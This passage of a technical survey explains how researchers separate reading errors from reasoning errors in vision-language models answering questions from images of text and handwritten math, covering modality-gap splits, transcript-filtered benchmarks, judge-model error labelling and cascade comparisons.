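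Repairs were more frequent in photographs. *Can Vision-Language Models Evaluate Handwritten Math?* (Nath, Bathina and colleagues, 2025) introduced FERMAT, a benchmark of solutions with planted errors that annotators copied out by hand and photographed. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama took 232 of these solutions, each with one wrong number after an equals sign. The ten open models wrote the correct value in 7 to 32% of readings. Only three times in total did they write a different value that was as far from the written one as the correct value was. The planned statistical test failed because its baseline did not fit these pages, but chance misreading can hardly explain such a large difference.

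Evaluators can detect a model's corrections only if their reference transcripts keep the writer's mistakes. For *OmniHandwritingOCR*, Guo, Zhang and Jiang (2026) instructed annotators to keep these mistakes when transcribing more than 30,000 images of student work. They also show examples in which Qwen2.5-VL-72B and InternVL3-78B corrected what the student wrote.

The obvious remedy is to tell the model not to correct anything. This helps, but not enough:

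- In FaithC4, the instruction roughly halved the damage from scrambling for Qwen3-VL-4B, but raised its error rate on clean pages from 0.29% to 0.66%.
- In DiploMat, it reduced repairs in all ten open models, but six still repaired far more often than confusion predicts.
- Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, used it on calculus quizzes at UC Irvine and still found corrections in just under 2% of samples.

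Kawakatsu and Ishiyama also cropped each symbol and had the models read it alone. Because the models could no longer see the whole sum, most of the repairs disappeared, but accuracy on true equations fell by 24 to 85 points.

### When correction is what the task needs

That loss of accuracy shows how much ordinary reading depends on context. Yu and colleagues compared GPT-4.1-mini, whose prompt included the problem statement, with Mathpix, a program that transcribes more literally. On 171 difficult solutions, 84% of GPT-4.1-mini's transcripts were good enough for grading, compared with 55% of Mathpix's. The researchers attribute the difference to the model's ability to resolve ambiguous handwriting from context, which also leads it to correct what students wrote.

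A model can use context to correct text it has no image of. In *Judge a Book by its Cover* (2025), GPT-4o saw the first page of a handwritten document but only garbled OCR output for the second. It changed "mide" to "wide", apparently because the writer's m and w looked alike on the first page. Karamolegkou and colleagues had a language model correct OCR output without the image, which improved results for four of seven Greek systems but worsened them for six of seven Arabic ones.

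Whether a correction is a fault depends on the question. In the cascade accuracy formula, a transcript that changes "Slove" to "Solve" counts as usable if the user wants the equation solved, but as damaged if they want the worksheet proofread. Legal documents and historical manuscripts often need a transcript that keeps the original errors.

In some tasks, the user wants the text corrected, and a faithful transcript may not be enough to do that. *ReViCo* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,229 real images, some with errors, and asked models to find and fix the mistakes. For example, a label on a jar of black vinegar has the Chinese character for "place" instead of the similar-sounding one for "vinegar". The models received either the image or a gold transcript that kept the error. The scores below are F1 for correcting individual words or characters.

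| Model | From the transcript alone | From the image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 23.6 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 27.3 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 31.7 | 35.1 |

The larger models did better with the image because the transcript omitted context they needed to resolve the errors. The benchmark favours this result, since annotators chose errors that could only be resolved from their surroundings. The 8B model still did better with text, perhaps partly because it could reason step by step with text but was instructed not to with images. The strongest models, ByteDance's Seed-2.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored far higher than all of these when working from images, at 83.7 and 80.1 respectively.

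## Which experiments separate reading failures from reasoning failures?

When a model answers 25 to the photographed line "Solve 2x² + 3 = 53", an evaluator can look for the cause by giving it the same problem as typed text and as its own transcript of the photograph. If the model also answers 25 to the typed line, the photograph is probably not the cause. If it solves the typed line but answers 25 from its transcript, the transcript has probably lost the exponent. If it solves both and fails only with the photograph, it can read the line and can solve the problem, but fails to do both at once.

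Because a model's answers vary between runs, its answer to a single question is weak evidence of whether it fails at reading or reasoning. Researchers instead compare its accuracy between conditions over hundreds of questions.

### The same problem as text and as an image

The simplest experiment gives a model the same problems as text and as images of that text, then measures the difference in accuracy, called the modality gap. A gap shows that something goes wrong with images, but misreading is only one possible cause.

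A model may also write less working when a problem is given as an image. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Sun and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B wrote an average of 617 characters per answer when it received text and 32 when it received an image. With so little working, it would make mistakes even on problems it had read perfectly. Lau and colleagues, whose prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning, found no such drop in the same model, which wrote about 949 tokens per answer from text and 985 from images. Evaluators should compare these lengths before attributing a gap between text and image accuracy to reading errors.

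Marking can also introduce errors. Lau and colleagues give an example in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B, working from an image, had to find what power of 4 equals 8. The model correctly worked out the exponent 3/2 but gave its final answer as 4 raised to the power 3/2. The marking program counted this as wrong because it did not match the reference answer, 3/2.

Adding a cascade, in which the model solves each question from its own transcript, shows how much misreading lowers accuracy when the result is compared with solving from the gold transcript. Ontalvilla and colleagues ran all the conditions on five sets of rendered questions. Llama 3.2 11B averaged 77.0% with the gold transcript, 74.5% with its own and 55.4% with the image. Its transcription errors therefore lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points, and answering directly from the image lowered it by another 19.

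The gold transcript sets an upper limit for the cascade, but not for direct inference. Ontalvilla and colleagues also asked models to count objects, either from a photograph or from a correct list of the objects in it. Molmo-7B counted correctly 56.6% of the time from the photograph but only 38.1% from the list, because it is bad at counting items in text. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 99.5% from the list. Without the list test, which checks the text skill alone, Molmo's results would look like a failure to see the objects.

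### Splitting the modality gap

Lau and colleagues put the three conditions into one equation:

text − image = (text − own transcript) + (own transcript − image)

Each word stands for the model's accuracy in that condition. The first bracket, the reading term, is the accuracy lost when the model's transcript replaces the original text. The second, the access term, is the further accuracy lost when the model solves from the image instead of the transcript. The equation always holds because the transcript score cancels out, so the results of interest are the sizes of the two terms.

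The experiment uses MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rendered as black text on a white background. Each model received every problem as text, as an image and as its own transcript of the image, three times in each form. The table gives average accuracy in per cent and the resulting terms in percentage points.

| Model | Text | Own transcript | Image | Gap | Reading term | Access term |
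|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 45.07 | 44.73 | 37.27 | 7.80 | 0.34 | 7.46 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.87 | 52.93 | 39.93 | 10.94 | −2.06 | 13.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.80 | 64.80 | 58.27 | 5.53 | −1.00 | 6.53 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.53 | 76.40 | 70.87 | 4.66 | −0.87 | 5.53 |

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the gap of 5.53 points splits into −1.00 for reading and 6.53 for access. The model did slightly better on its own transcripts than on the original problems, probably by chance rather than because reading errors helped it. Across the three runs, scores had a standard deviation of 1.06 points for text and 0.87 for the transcripts, which gives the difference a standard deviation of about 1.4. A result of −1.00, or five problems in 500, is therefore indistinguishable from zero. The access term is about seven times its own standard deviation.

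Chance is a weaker explanation for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Its reading term is −2.06, and its scores varied by only 0.12 and 0.50 points between runs. A correct transcript can still differ from the original in spacing or in how it writes a formula, and the model may do better with its own version. Lau and colleagues say the reading term also captures formatting changes. A small gain from formatting could offset a small loss from misreading, so a term near zero does not prove that the model read everything correctly.

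The reading term increased when reading got harder. Lau and colleagues also drew the problems as square images, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B transcribed 87.3% of these correctly, down from 92.9%. Its reading term rose from −2.06 to 2.94, while the access term barely changed, from 13.00 to 12.86.

The split is less stable across studies. Ontalvilla and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same 500 problems. It scored 65.6% with the gold transcript, 61.8% with its own and 61.8% with the image. The reading term is 3.8 points and the access term is zero, almost the reverse of what Lau and colleagues found. The two groups drew the images and worded the prompts differently, and either difference could matter. The equation therefore describes a model together with a particular set of images and prompts, and results from one such set are not enough to call the gap "mostly reasoning".

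Separating reading failures from reasoning failures also requires all three conditions. Lau and colleagues tested three stronger models, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.6 Flash, only on text and on images. On GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, Gemma's accuracy fell from 76.1% on text to 66.0% on images, and Gemini's from 82.0% to 77.8%. Without the third condition, we can't tell how much of the loss comes from reading.

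### Wrong answers after a correct transcription

Counting individual problems can supplement averages. Lau and colleagues had each model solve problems from images and transcribe the same images in a separate call, then sorted the answers by whether the transcription was correct. Of 500 problems, Qwen3-VL-8B transcribed 484 correctly. It solved 351 of those from the images, and 5 of the 16 it transcribed incorrectly. Lau and colleagues stress that 133 of its 144 wrong answers (92.36%) came on problems it had transcribed correctly.

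That share mostly reflects how rarely the model misreads, so it isn't decisive. Since 96.8% of all transcriptions were correct, about 96.8% of the wrong answers would fall on correctly transcribed problems even if misreading had no effect on the answers. The actual share is lower, which suggests that misreading does some harm.

Accuracy within each group is more informative. The model solved 72.5% of the problems it had transcribed correctly (351/484) and 31.3% of those it had misread (5/16). The second figure is a rough estimate because it comes from only 16 problems, and some of those may have been harder to solve as well as harder to read.

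The 72.5% should then be compared with the model's 75.5% accuracy on text, but that figure covers all 500 problems, including the 16 misread ones. On the other 484, its text accuracy must be between 74.7%, if it solved all 16 misread problems from text, and 78.0%, if it solved none of them. Working from the image therefore lowered its accuracy by 2.2 to 5.5 points on problems it could transcribe, a net loss of 11 to 27 problems. Most of the 133 wrong answers are on problems that the model would also have got wrong from text, where it would miss about 106 to 122 of the 484.

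The other models show the same pattern (all figures in per cent):

| Model | Problems transcribed correctly | Wrong answers that follow a correct transcription | Accuracy after a correct transcription | Accuracy after a faulty one | Accuracy on text, all problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 90.0 | 86.1 | 40.7 | 14.0 | 45.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.2 | 91.7 | 41.0 | 26.5 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 97.6 | 95.7 | 59.0 | 25.0 | 63.8 |
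| Qwen3-VL-8B | 96.8 | 92.4 | 72.5 | 31.3 | 75.5 |

In the same worst-case calculation, all three Qwen models still show a loss on correctly transcribed problems. InternVL3.5-1B does not, but its worst case is far-fetched because a model that solves 45% of problems would have to have solved all 50 of those it misread. The effect is real but much smaller than one would expect from the 92% figure. Lau and colleagues use it to choose training problems for a method they call TIGER.

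### Reading on request and reading while solving

These experiments all assume that if a model can transcribe the text when asked, it also read the text correctly when it solved the problem from the image. But the transcript and the solution come from separate calls. A model that transcribes correctly when copying is its only task may still misread a sign or an exponent while solving the problem, and never write down what it read.

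When Kawakatsu and Ishiyama used false equations to catch silent corrections, some models named the written digit correctly and then put a different one into the equation in the same reply. Such a model would score perfectly on a separate transcription call.

The access term covers every loss between a good transcript and direct inference, so it can include misreadings too, and attributing that loss to reasoning failure is an interpretation.

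A model's working sometimes shows whether it misread a problem or made a mistake in solving it. One of Lau and colleagues' problems asks for the number of pairs of integers (a, b) with |a + bi| ≤ 5. Given the problem as an image, Qwen3-VL-8B restated the condition correctly and turned it into a² + b² ≤ 25, but listed seven possible values of b for a = 2 when there are nine. It made similar mistakes later and reached 63 instead of 81. It had read the problem correctly while solving it, and when given the problem as text, it counted correctly. An evaluator could check every restatement, but not every model restates the problem, and a correct restatement doesn't rule out a misreading later in the answer.

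### Scoring only what the model transcribes perfectly

REST, a benchmark by van Sprang and colleagues, compares models' answers across formats. Each model first transcribes the image, and the main scores exclude every question with a transcription error. The remaining questions appear as text, as an image, and in a mixed form with part of the question given as text and part shown as an image.

Van Sprang and colleagues score consistency as well as accuracy, because equal accuracy can hide different answers. They define three measures:

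- The Render-Equivalence Rate is the share of all questions on which the model gives the same answer in all three forms.
- The Cross-Modality Failure Rate takes the questions that the model gets right in at least one form, and gives the share of them that it gets wrong in another.
- Max Modal Coverage is the share of all questions that the model gets right in at least one form.

A hypothetical model that answers five questions shows how they differ:

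| Question | Correct answer | From text | From image | From mixed form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 20 | 18 | 20 | 21 |

The model gets three of the five questions right from text and three right from images, so its modality gap is zero. It gives the same answer in all forms only on questions 1 and 4, for a Render-Equivalence Rate of 40%. It gets four questions right in at least one form, for a Max Modal Coverage of 80%, but fails on three of those four in some other form, for a Cross-Modality Failure Rate of 75%. The modality gap doesn't reflect these inconsistencies, because a question the model gets right from text but wrong from an image cancels one it gets right from an image but wrong from text.

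The Render-Equivalence Rate counts question 4 as a success because the model gives the same wrong answer in all three forms. Max Modal Coverage can reward lucky guesses, since a model gets three attempts at each question. A model that guessed independently among four options in each form would get at least one right on 58% of questions. For that reason, van Sprang and colleagues illustrate coverage with arithmetic problems that have no options to guess from.

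The filter matters more when the images are harder to read. On REST's large, clean print, leaving out the misread questions changed no model's Render-Equivalence Rate by more than 1.6 points. A harder version, REST+, renders each question in ten ways, some at low resolution. On REST+, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a rate of 65.7% on the questions it could transcribe and 45.8% on all of them. Without the filter, an evaluator would have attributed that 20-point difference to inconsistent reasoning, when it came from small, blurred letters.

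The filter compares only letters and digits. REST contains puzzles with lines such as "3B − A + 2C = ?", where each letter stands for a number. If a transcript has a plus in place of the minus, it still reduces to 3BA2C and passes as perfect. With A = 2, B = 4 and C = 5, the correct result is 20, but the misread line gives 24, which the analysis would record as a reasoning failure. Such errors must have been rare in REST, since including symbols in the comparison left its consistency scores unchanged.

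Filtering also means that models are scored on different questions. On MMLU, a broad test of school and university knowledge, Gemma 3 4B transcribed 73.4% of the questions perfectly and GPT-5-mini 98.5%. Gemma's remaining questions are probably shorter and easier. Comparing one model's text and image scores is still fair, because both come from the same questions.

### Keeping the solver fixed

Most pictures, unlike rendered text, have no gold transcript, but an older design avoids the need for one. In *Prism*, Qiao, Duan and colleagues (2024) had a vision-language model describe an image, then gave the description and the question to a text-only solver, GPT-3.5. They kept the same solver while changing the model that wrote the descriptions, so they took the accuracy of the answers as a measure of how well each model had extracted the visual information. Mukherjee and Ghosh use the same design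 to compare readers on entrance examination questions.

MMStar is a benchmark that leaves out questions a model could answer without the picture. GPT-3.5 answered 48.4% of its questions correctly when it worked from GPT-4o's descriptions of the pictures. The score rose to 54.5% when GPT-3.5 first saw the question and wrote instructions on what to look for, so what looks like weak perception can partly be due to a description that left out the relevant detail.

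Changing the solver tests reasoning rather than reading. Most small models scored higher when GPT-3.5 answered from their descriptions than when they answered directly from the image, which suggests that their own reasoning had limited their scores. The strongest models tended to score lower with GPT-3.5 as the solver. To test whether splitting the task was itself harmful, Qiao and colleagues had GPT-4o both describe the image and answer from its description. It scored 61% this way and 61.6% directly, so describing the image first lowered the score only slightly for that model on those questions.

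The measure still depends on the solver and on how refusals are scored. GPT-3.5 often declined to answer because the description contained too few clues, and Qiao and colleagues counted every refusal as a failure of perception. A more cautious solver would therefore have lowered every reader's perception score. When they compared solvers, they replaced refusals with random guesses, so the 54.5% and the 61% are not directly comparable. A strong reader can also do some of the reasoning in its description, such as stating a total when the chart shows only the parts, and the measure counts this as perception.

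### Rerunning the reasoning on the gold reading

The *Prism* design ranks readers but does not measure the share of images that a model reads correctly. *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures this directly, using images that have only one correct reading. One of its tasks is Sudoku, where the correct reading is the partly filled grid of handwritten digits. The other is graph colouring, where the image shows seven to nine points, some of them joined by lines, and the correct reading is the list of lines. The model must colour the points with as few colours as possible so that no joined pair shares a colour.

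The model writes its reading of the image first, then its reasoning. Perception accuracy is the share of images whose written reading exactly matches the correct one. End-to-end accuracy is the share of final answers that are right for the real image.

Reasoning accuracy is harder to define, because the model reasons from whatever it has read. Checking whether the answer is right for the model's own reading can overstate reasoning accuracy, because a misreading can make the problem easier than the one in the picture. For example, suppose a graph has three points, A, B and C, each joined to the other two, so a correct colouring needs three colours. If the model misses the line between A and C, it might colour A and C red and B blue. That solution is correct for the graph it wrote down, so it counts as correct reasoning, and a model that kept missing lines would score very well.

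The bias can also go the other way. A misread digit in a Sudoku can leave a grid with no solution, and then even flawless reasoning counts as wrong under this measure.

Wu and colleagues therefore replace the model's reading with the correct one and have the model reason again. The share of correct answers in this rerun is the counterfactual reasoning accuracy. In the example, the model receives all three lines and has to find the three-colour solution itself. Its reading errors can no longer make the task easier or harder.

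After ordinary reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct final answers), Qwen3-VL-2B read 22.6% of graph-colouring images exactly, answered 18.8% correctly from start to finish, and answered 31.0% correctly when given the right reading. Perfect reading would raise its score by about 12 points. Perfect reasoning on the graphs it already reads correctly would raise it by only about 4, or perhaps slightly more if some of its correct answers came from misread graphs. Wu and colleagues found that this kind of training improves reasoning more than reading, which fits with reading being the larger obstacle here.

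If reading and reasoning succeeded independently, the model would get about 7% of the problems right end to end (0.226 × 0.310), but it gets 18.8% right. A graph with few lines is probably easier both to read and to colour, and the model can miss a line and still colour the graph correctly.

The rerun also leaves the image in the prompt beside the correct reading, and the image may still affect the answer. When Lau and colleagues gave models both the typed problem and its image, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 43.3%, against 50.9% with the text alone, and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 73.1%, against 75.5%. If the same happens in graph colouring, the counterfactual measure underestimates how well a model reasons from text. It would then be closer to an estimate of how well the model reasons with the image in view, which may be more useful to someone who plans to use direct inference.

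### Images without a gold transcript

Wu and colleagues chose artificial tasks because real benchmarks seldom include a record of what the model should have seen, and for many pictures it is hard to say what a complete record would contain. Two people describing the same geometry figure will choose different words and details. Both descriptions may be good enough to solve the problem, but at least one would fail an exact comparison with a single reference.

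For some photographs, a single name can do the work of a gold transcript. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, studied questions about landmarks, celebrities, logos, paintings, plants and animals, such as the year in which a pictured actor was born. They dropped yes-or-no questions and questions that offered a choice of answers. They also replaced each picture with a white canvas and removed every question that any of their four models could still answer. Together, the two filters cut 10,700 questions to 6,979. Then they tested each model in steps:

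1. They asked whether the picture shows the actor, by name, and repeated the question with three wrong names. The model had to say yes to the right name and no to all the others.
2. If the model passed, they checked its answer to the original question.
3. If that answer was wrong, they asked again with the name included, as in "What year was Tom Cruise born?", while the picture stayed in the prompt.

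If a model fails the name check, it has not recognised the actor. If it passes but answers correctly only when the question includes the name, it knows the fact but could not recall it from the picture. If it fails even with the name in the question, it probably does not know the fact.

Confirming that a picture shows a particular person is easier than naming them, and a model that answered yes or no at random would pass all four questions one time in sixteen. Some failures to recognise the actor will therefore be labelled as failures to recall the fact. Vo and colleagues describe their labels as operational, meaning that each one records how a model behaved in a set of tests. They warn against treating a label as the true cause of an error or assuming that every error has only one cause.

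## How reliable is it to sort wrong answers by cause?

An evaluator can also look for the cause of a wrong answer in the model's written solution. When a model answers 25 to the photographed equation, its working may show whether it dropped the exponent or forgot to take the root. A person, or a judge model (a second model that marks the first one's work), reads each wrong solution and labels what went wrong. Labelling needs no further answers from the model, unlike the swap experiments, which give a model the same problem in several forms. It does need enough written working and a reliable labeller.

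### Building the categories

Before anyone can label errors, someone has to choose the labels. Sun and colleagues derived theirs from the errors themselves, following grounded theory, a method from sociology. They worked in three steps:

1. In open coding, GPT-5.2 received 1,000 wrong answers, sampled evenly across models, datasets and input forms, along with the questions and correct answers. It described each failure briefly and either reused an existing label or proposed a new one. This produced 415 labels.
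2. In constant comparison, GPT-5.2 checked further errors against the existing labels, and a person approved or rejected every new label, merger and rewording. The process ended when 50 errors in a row had added nothing new.
3. In axial coding, a human expert grouped the labels into seven categories, plus one for miscellaneous errors.

The researchers then labelled up to 150 wrong answers for each of 40 model-dataset pairs, 5,245 answers in total. The whole analysis cost about 500 dollars in model calls, or roughly ten cents per error.

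### Measuring agreement between labellers

If two labellers often disagree about the same error, the labels say little about its cause. Counting how often they agree is not enough, because labellers who use one category most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_o is the share of cases on which the labellers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

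Sun and colleagues compared three sets of labels on a sample of 50 errors: one that two human experts had agreed on, one from GPT-5.2 and one from Claude Opus 4.5.

| Pair | Agreement (%) | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts and GPT-5.2 | 75.0 | 0.57 |
| Human experts and Claude | 81.8 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | 79.5 | 0.64 |

The first row implies a chance agreement of about 42%, since (0.75 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) is 0.57. That is high for eight categories, but according to the labelling prompt, two of them, factual recall and reasoning, cover about 90% of errors. By the usual convention, a κ of 0.57 is moderate agreement and 0.69 is substantial. The percentages in the table fit 44 errors (33, 36 and 35 out of 44), so six of the 50 seem to have dropped out. With 44 errors, a κ of 0.57 has a standard error of about 0.11, so the differences between the three pairs could be due to chance.

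Sun and colleagues report that disagreement was greatest over whether an error was one of fact or reasoning. They acknowledge that their main claim, that image input leaves knowledge and reasoning intact, depends on this distinction.

### What the error shares can support

Calculation errors made up 11.1% of the wrong answers from text and 16.7% of those from images. Format errors, where the answer is right but its presentation is wrong, rose from 5.9% to 8.0%. The shares of factual and reasoning errors hardly changed. Sun and colleagues conclude that images leave a model's knowledge and logic intact but make it less likely to work step by step, which would have caught arithmetic errors.

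These percentages are shares of the wrong answers, so the share for one cause can stay constant while the number of errors from that cause grows. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 problems wrong when they are given as text and 40 wrong when they are given as images, and 30% of the errors in each group are reasoning errors. The number of reasoning errors doubles from 6 to 12, even though their share is the same.

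The mix of datasets also affects the comparison. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Qwen3-VL-8B got about 85 problems wrong when they were given as text and more than 900 when they were given as images. Calculation errors are the most common type on that dataset, so the sample of image errors probably contains more of them simply because it contains more GSM8K problems. When the researchers compared text and images within the same model and dataset, the difference in calculation errors was no longer statistically significant, but the differences in format errors, incomplete answers and miscellaneous errors were significant.

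The categories also barely cover reading failures. The closest is "question interpretation", for a model that misread the question, and the prompt describes it as rarely used. The prompt also assigns any error involving numbers to calculation, so a misread price could easily be labelled a calculation error.

Wrong answers are harder to sort by cause when they are short. One GSM8K problem asks how fast a hiker must walk the last part of a 12-mile trail to average 4 miles per hour. Given the problem as text, Qwen3-VL-8B worked through it and got the correct answer, 6. Given the problem as an image, it wrote only "12". A labeller can't tell from that whether the model misread a distance or made an arithmetic mistake.

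### Misreadings behind correct answers

Labellers usually look only at wrong answers, but a model can misread an image and still answer correctly. Kanade and Ganu (2025), in *Do You See Me*, collected 150 IQ-style puzzles, most of them about completing a pattern of shapes. They read the solutions of Claude Sonnet 3.5, the best model they tried, and marked errors of perception, reasoning and arithmetic. The model got 41% of the puzzles right. Of the solutions with correct answers, 29.0% contained a perception error and only 54.8% contained no error.

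The percentages correspond to 18 and 34 of 62 correct answers, so the true rate of perception errors could be from about 18% to 40%. Still, final accuracy clearly didn't reflect a good deal of misreading. Some of the correct answers that involved a misreading may have been lucky guesses, and in others the misread detail may not have mattered.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 dates from 2024, and the newer figures come from a different method. In *See, Think, Use*, Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked models whether an object was present in a photograph, using originals and copies with a known object removed. They separately asked the model to draw a box around every instance of the object. They classed a correct answer as "right without seeing" if the boxes were wrong. Such answers made up 10.7% of all answers for Qwen3-VL-8B and 35.5% for InternVL3.5-8B, or about 12% and 42% of their correct answers.

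These rates cannot simply replace the 29%. A model can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question correctly half the time, and drawing accurate boxes is a separate skill. On a test with small objects in large photographs, InternVL's boxes were right for only 0.5% of the questions, but it answered 52.9% correctly, compared with 35.1% without any image, so it probably got more from the images than its boxes indicate.

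### Can a model do the labelling?

Sorting errors by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly use judge models. *MMErroR* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models do this. GPT-5 wrote solutions to questions about images, and each solution contained one planted error: a misperception, wrong knowledge, a misunderstood question or faulty reasoning. Twenty professors and doctoral students checked 10,000 drafts, and 1,997 remained after a further quality check.

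Twelve models were asked to name the type of error. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, was right in 66.65% of cases, compared with 76% to 90% for human experts and 23% for random choice. Knowledge errors make up 44% of the set, so always choosing that label would have beaten three of the six open models. When Gemini was not told that the solution contained an error, its score fell to 61.39%.

Newer models would probably do better. But the real task is harder than this test in some respects, because the experts removed every error that fitted more than one category. The test set also contains no correct solutions, so it can't show how often a judge finds fault with them.

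A judge also needs to see the image. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Seeing to Thinking*, used Claude Haiku 4.5 to look for perception errors in answers to visual mathematics questions, and attributed 86.9% of Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers to them. The printed judge prompt has fields for the question, the model's answer and the correct answer, but not for the image. If the judge did not see the image, it could only infer a misreading, for instance when the reasoning looked sound but the answer was wrong. It would then count a subtle reasoning error that it missed as a misreading.

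The researchers checked 40 of the judgements by hand and agreed with 33 (82.5%). How good that is depends on which answers they sampled, because the judge flagged misreading in 28% of all the answers but 86.9% of the wrong ones. Assuming people would use the label as often as the judge did, κ (agreement corrected for chance) is about 0.57 if the 40 came from all the answers, but only about 0.23 if they came from the wrong ones. The 86.9% is therefore weak evidence that misreading is the main cause.

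In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) gave their judges the image. Each judge described the image, split a solution into steps, marked each step as perception or reasoning, and decided whether each perception step was true to the image. On 300 solutions, the researchers measured the judges' agreement with two human annotators using the intraclass correlation, a measure for numerical ratings on which 1 is perfect agreement. Claude Sonnet 4, the best judge, scored 0.93 on which steps were perception but only 0.69 on whether those steps were true to the image. A judge can easily tell from the text alone that a step is about the image, but to check the step it must read the image correctly, and it is itself a vision-language model with the same kinds of weakness.

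### Which error came first?

A wrong solution often contains several errors. Suppose a photographed line is 2x² + 8 = 58, but a model reads the 58 as 53. It reaches x² = 22.5 and gives the root as 4.5, when it is about 4.74. The solution now contains both a misreading and an arithmetic error. If the model had read the line correctly, it would have reached x² = 25 and been very unlikely to get the root wrong, so the misreading made the arithmetic error more likely.

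Sun and colleagues told their annotators to label the root cause and ignore its symptoms. An example from Wu, Chen and colleagues shows why this is sensible. A model attached the side length 73 to the wrong angle of a figure, repeated the mistake each time it rechecked the image, and built a long solution on it.

Labelling wrong answers by their first error is biased towards misreadings. A model usually reads before it reasons, so when a solution contains both a misreading and an unrelated reasoning error, the misreading usually gets the label. Suppose that of 100 wrong answers, 30 contain only a misreading, 50 only a reasoning error, and 20 a misreading followed by an unrelated reasoning error. The first-error rule attributes 50 of the failures to reading, but perfect reading would fix only 30, because the other 20 would still contain the reasoning error.

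Annotators can instead mark every error, as Kanade and Ganu did, though the shares then add up to more than 100%. Shi and colleagues avoided the problem by planting exactly one error per solution, and they note that their benchmark leaves out chains of errors. In real solutions, a labeller has to guess what the model would have done without the first error. Rerunning the model on the correct text measures this.

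### Working that does not show the cause

All labelling of wrong answers by cause assumes that the written solution shows how the model reached its answer. Uppaal and colleagues point out that a model can answer directly from a pattern it learned in training and write the steps as a justification. In that case, a misreading in those steps did not cause the wrong answer. Similarly, a faultless description of the image does not prove that the model used it.

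They tried to repair solutions by finding the first untrue perception step, having the model rewrite it, and letting the model continue from there. The steps became much more faithful to the image, while accuracy held steady and often improved somewhat. If most written misreadings had determined the answer, correcting them should have raised accuracy more, although a later reasoning error can remain after a step is repaired.

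### One error, several names

Two careful teams may report different shares of errors for each cause because they sort errors differently. *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026), which presents a benchmark of everyday visual puzzles, separates perceptual, reasoning and format errors. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) adds a category called "language dominance" for cases where the model perceives the evidence correctly but answers from prior expectation.

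| Work | A misread number counts as | A slip in arithmetic counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | question interpretation or calculation | calculation |
| Kanade and Ganu | perception | arithmetic |
| Shi and colleagues | perception | reasoning |
| *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* | perception | reasoning |
| *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* | perception | reasoning |

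Some errors fit none of the usual categories. Ding and colleagues describe a picture of a pig edited to change its number of legs. Qwen3-VL-8B drew boxes that matched the edited picture but still gave the wrong number, which they call a failure to use what the model saw. A labeller limited to perception and reasoning would have to choose one of them anyway, so the share of perception errors in one paper can't be compared with the share in another without comparing their definitions.

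### Images without a correct transcript

Labelling is still often the only practical method, because it works on images for which nobody has written a correct transcript. A labeller can judge the statement "angle B is 40 degrees" by looking at the figure, without a complete description of it. *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* includes an error analysis of puzzles about spotting differences between pictures, counting patterns and positions in board games, where a gold transcript would be hard to define. Labellers attributed about 90% of Qwen3-VL-235B's wrong answers to perception and reasoning errors combined. They found that perception failed mainly in making sense of the scene, locating things and counting.

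Labels can also help a model correct itself. Shi and colleagues gave 200 of their questions, together with the flawed solutions, to Gemini 3 Pro, and it answered 82.5% correctly. When they also told it which step was wrong, it got 84.0%, and when they told it the type of error, it got 90.5%.

When correct transcripts exist for some of the images, an evaluator can test the labels by having the model answer again from the correct text. If the labels are accurate, most of the errors labelled as misreadings should disappear, and most of those labelled as reasoning errors should remain.

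## Which design scores higher when the image contains only text?

Transcribe-then-solve pipelines are most competitive on images that contain only text, because a correct transcript keeps all the information in the image. There, they usually score higher than direct inference with small or older models and roughly the same with the strongest ones. Studies disagree widely about the size of the difference, and sometimes about which design scores higher. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in their prompts.

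### Seven open models with step-by-step prompts

Ontalvilla and colleagues rendered five sets of text questions as images: GSM8K (school word problems), an easy and a harder set of school science questions from ARC, MMLU (general knowledge) and MATH-500 (competition mathematics). Seven open models answered them under each design, always with an instruction to reason step by step. The table gives average accuracy over the five sets in per cent, and its last column gives the cascade's lead over direct inference in percentage points.

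| Model | Gold transcript | Direct inference | One-call transcription | Cascade | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6-Vicuna-13B | 47.86 | 18.93 | 34.77 | 41.12 | 22.19 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 76.98 | 55.40 | 55.96 | 74.46 | 19.06 |
| LLaVA 1.6-Mistral-7B | 54.31 | 29.12 | 43.00 | 45.67 | 16.55 |
| Molmo-7B | 66.25 | 53.07 | 54.06 | 61.83 | 8.76 |
| Molmo-72B | 86.20 | 75.44 | 78.11 | 80.88 | 5.44 |
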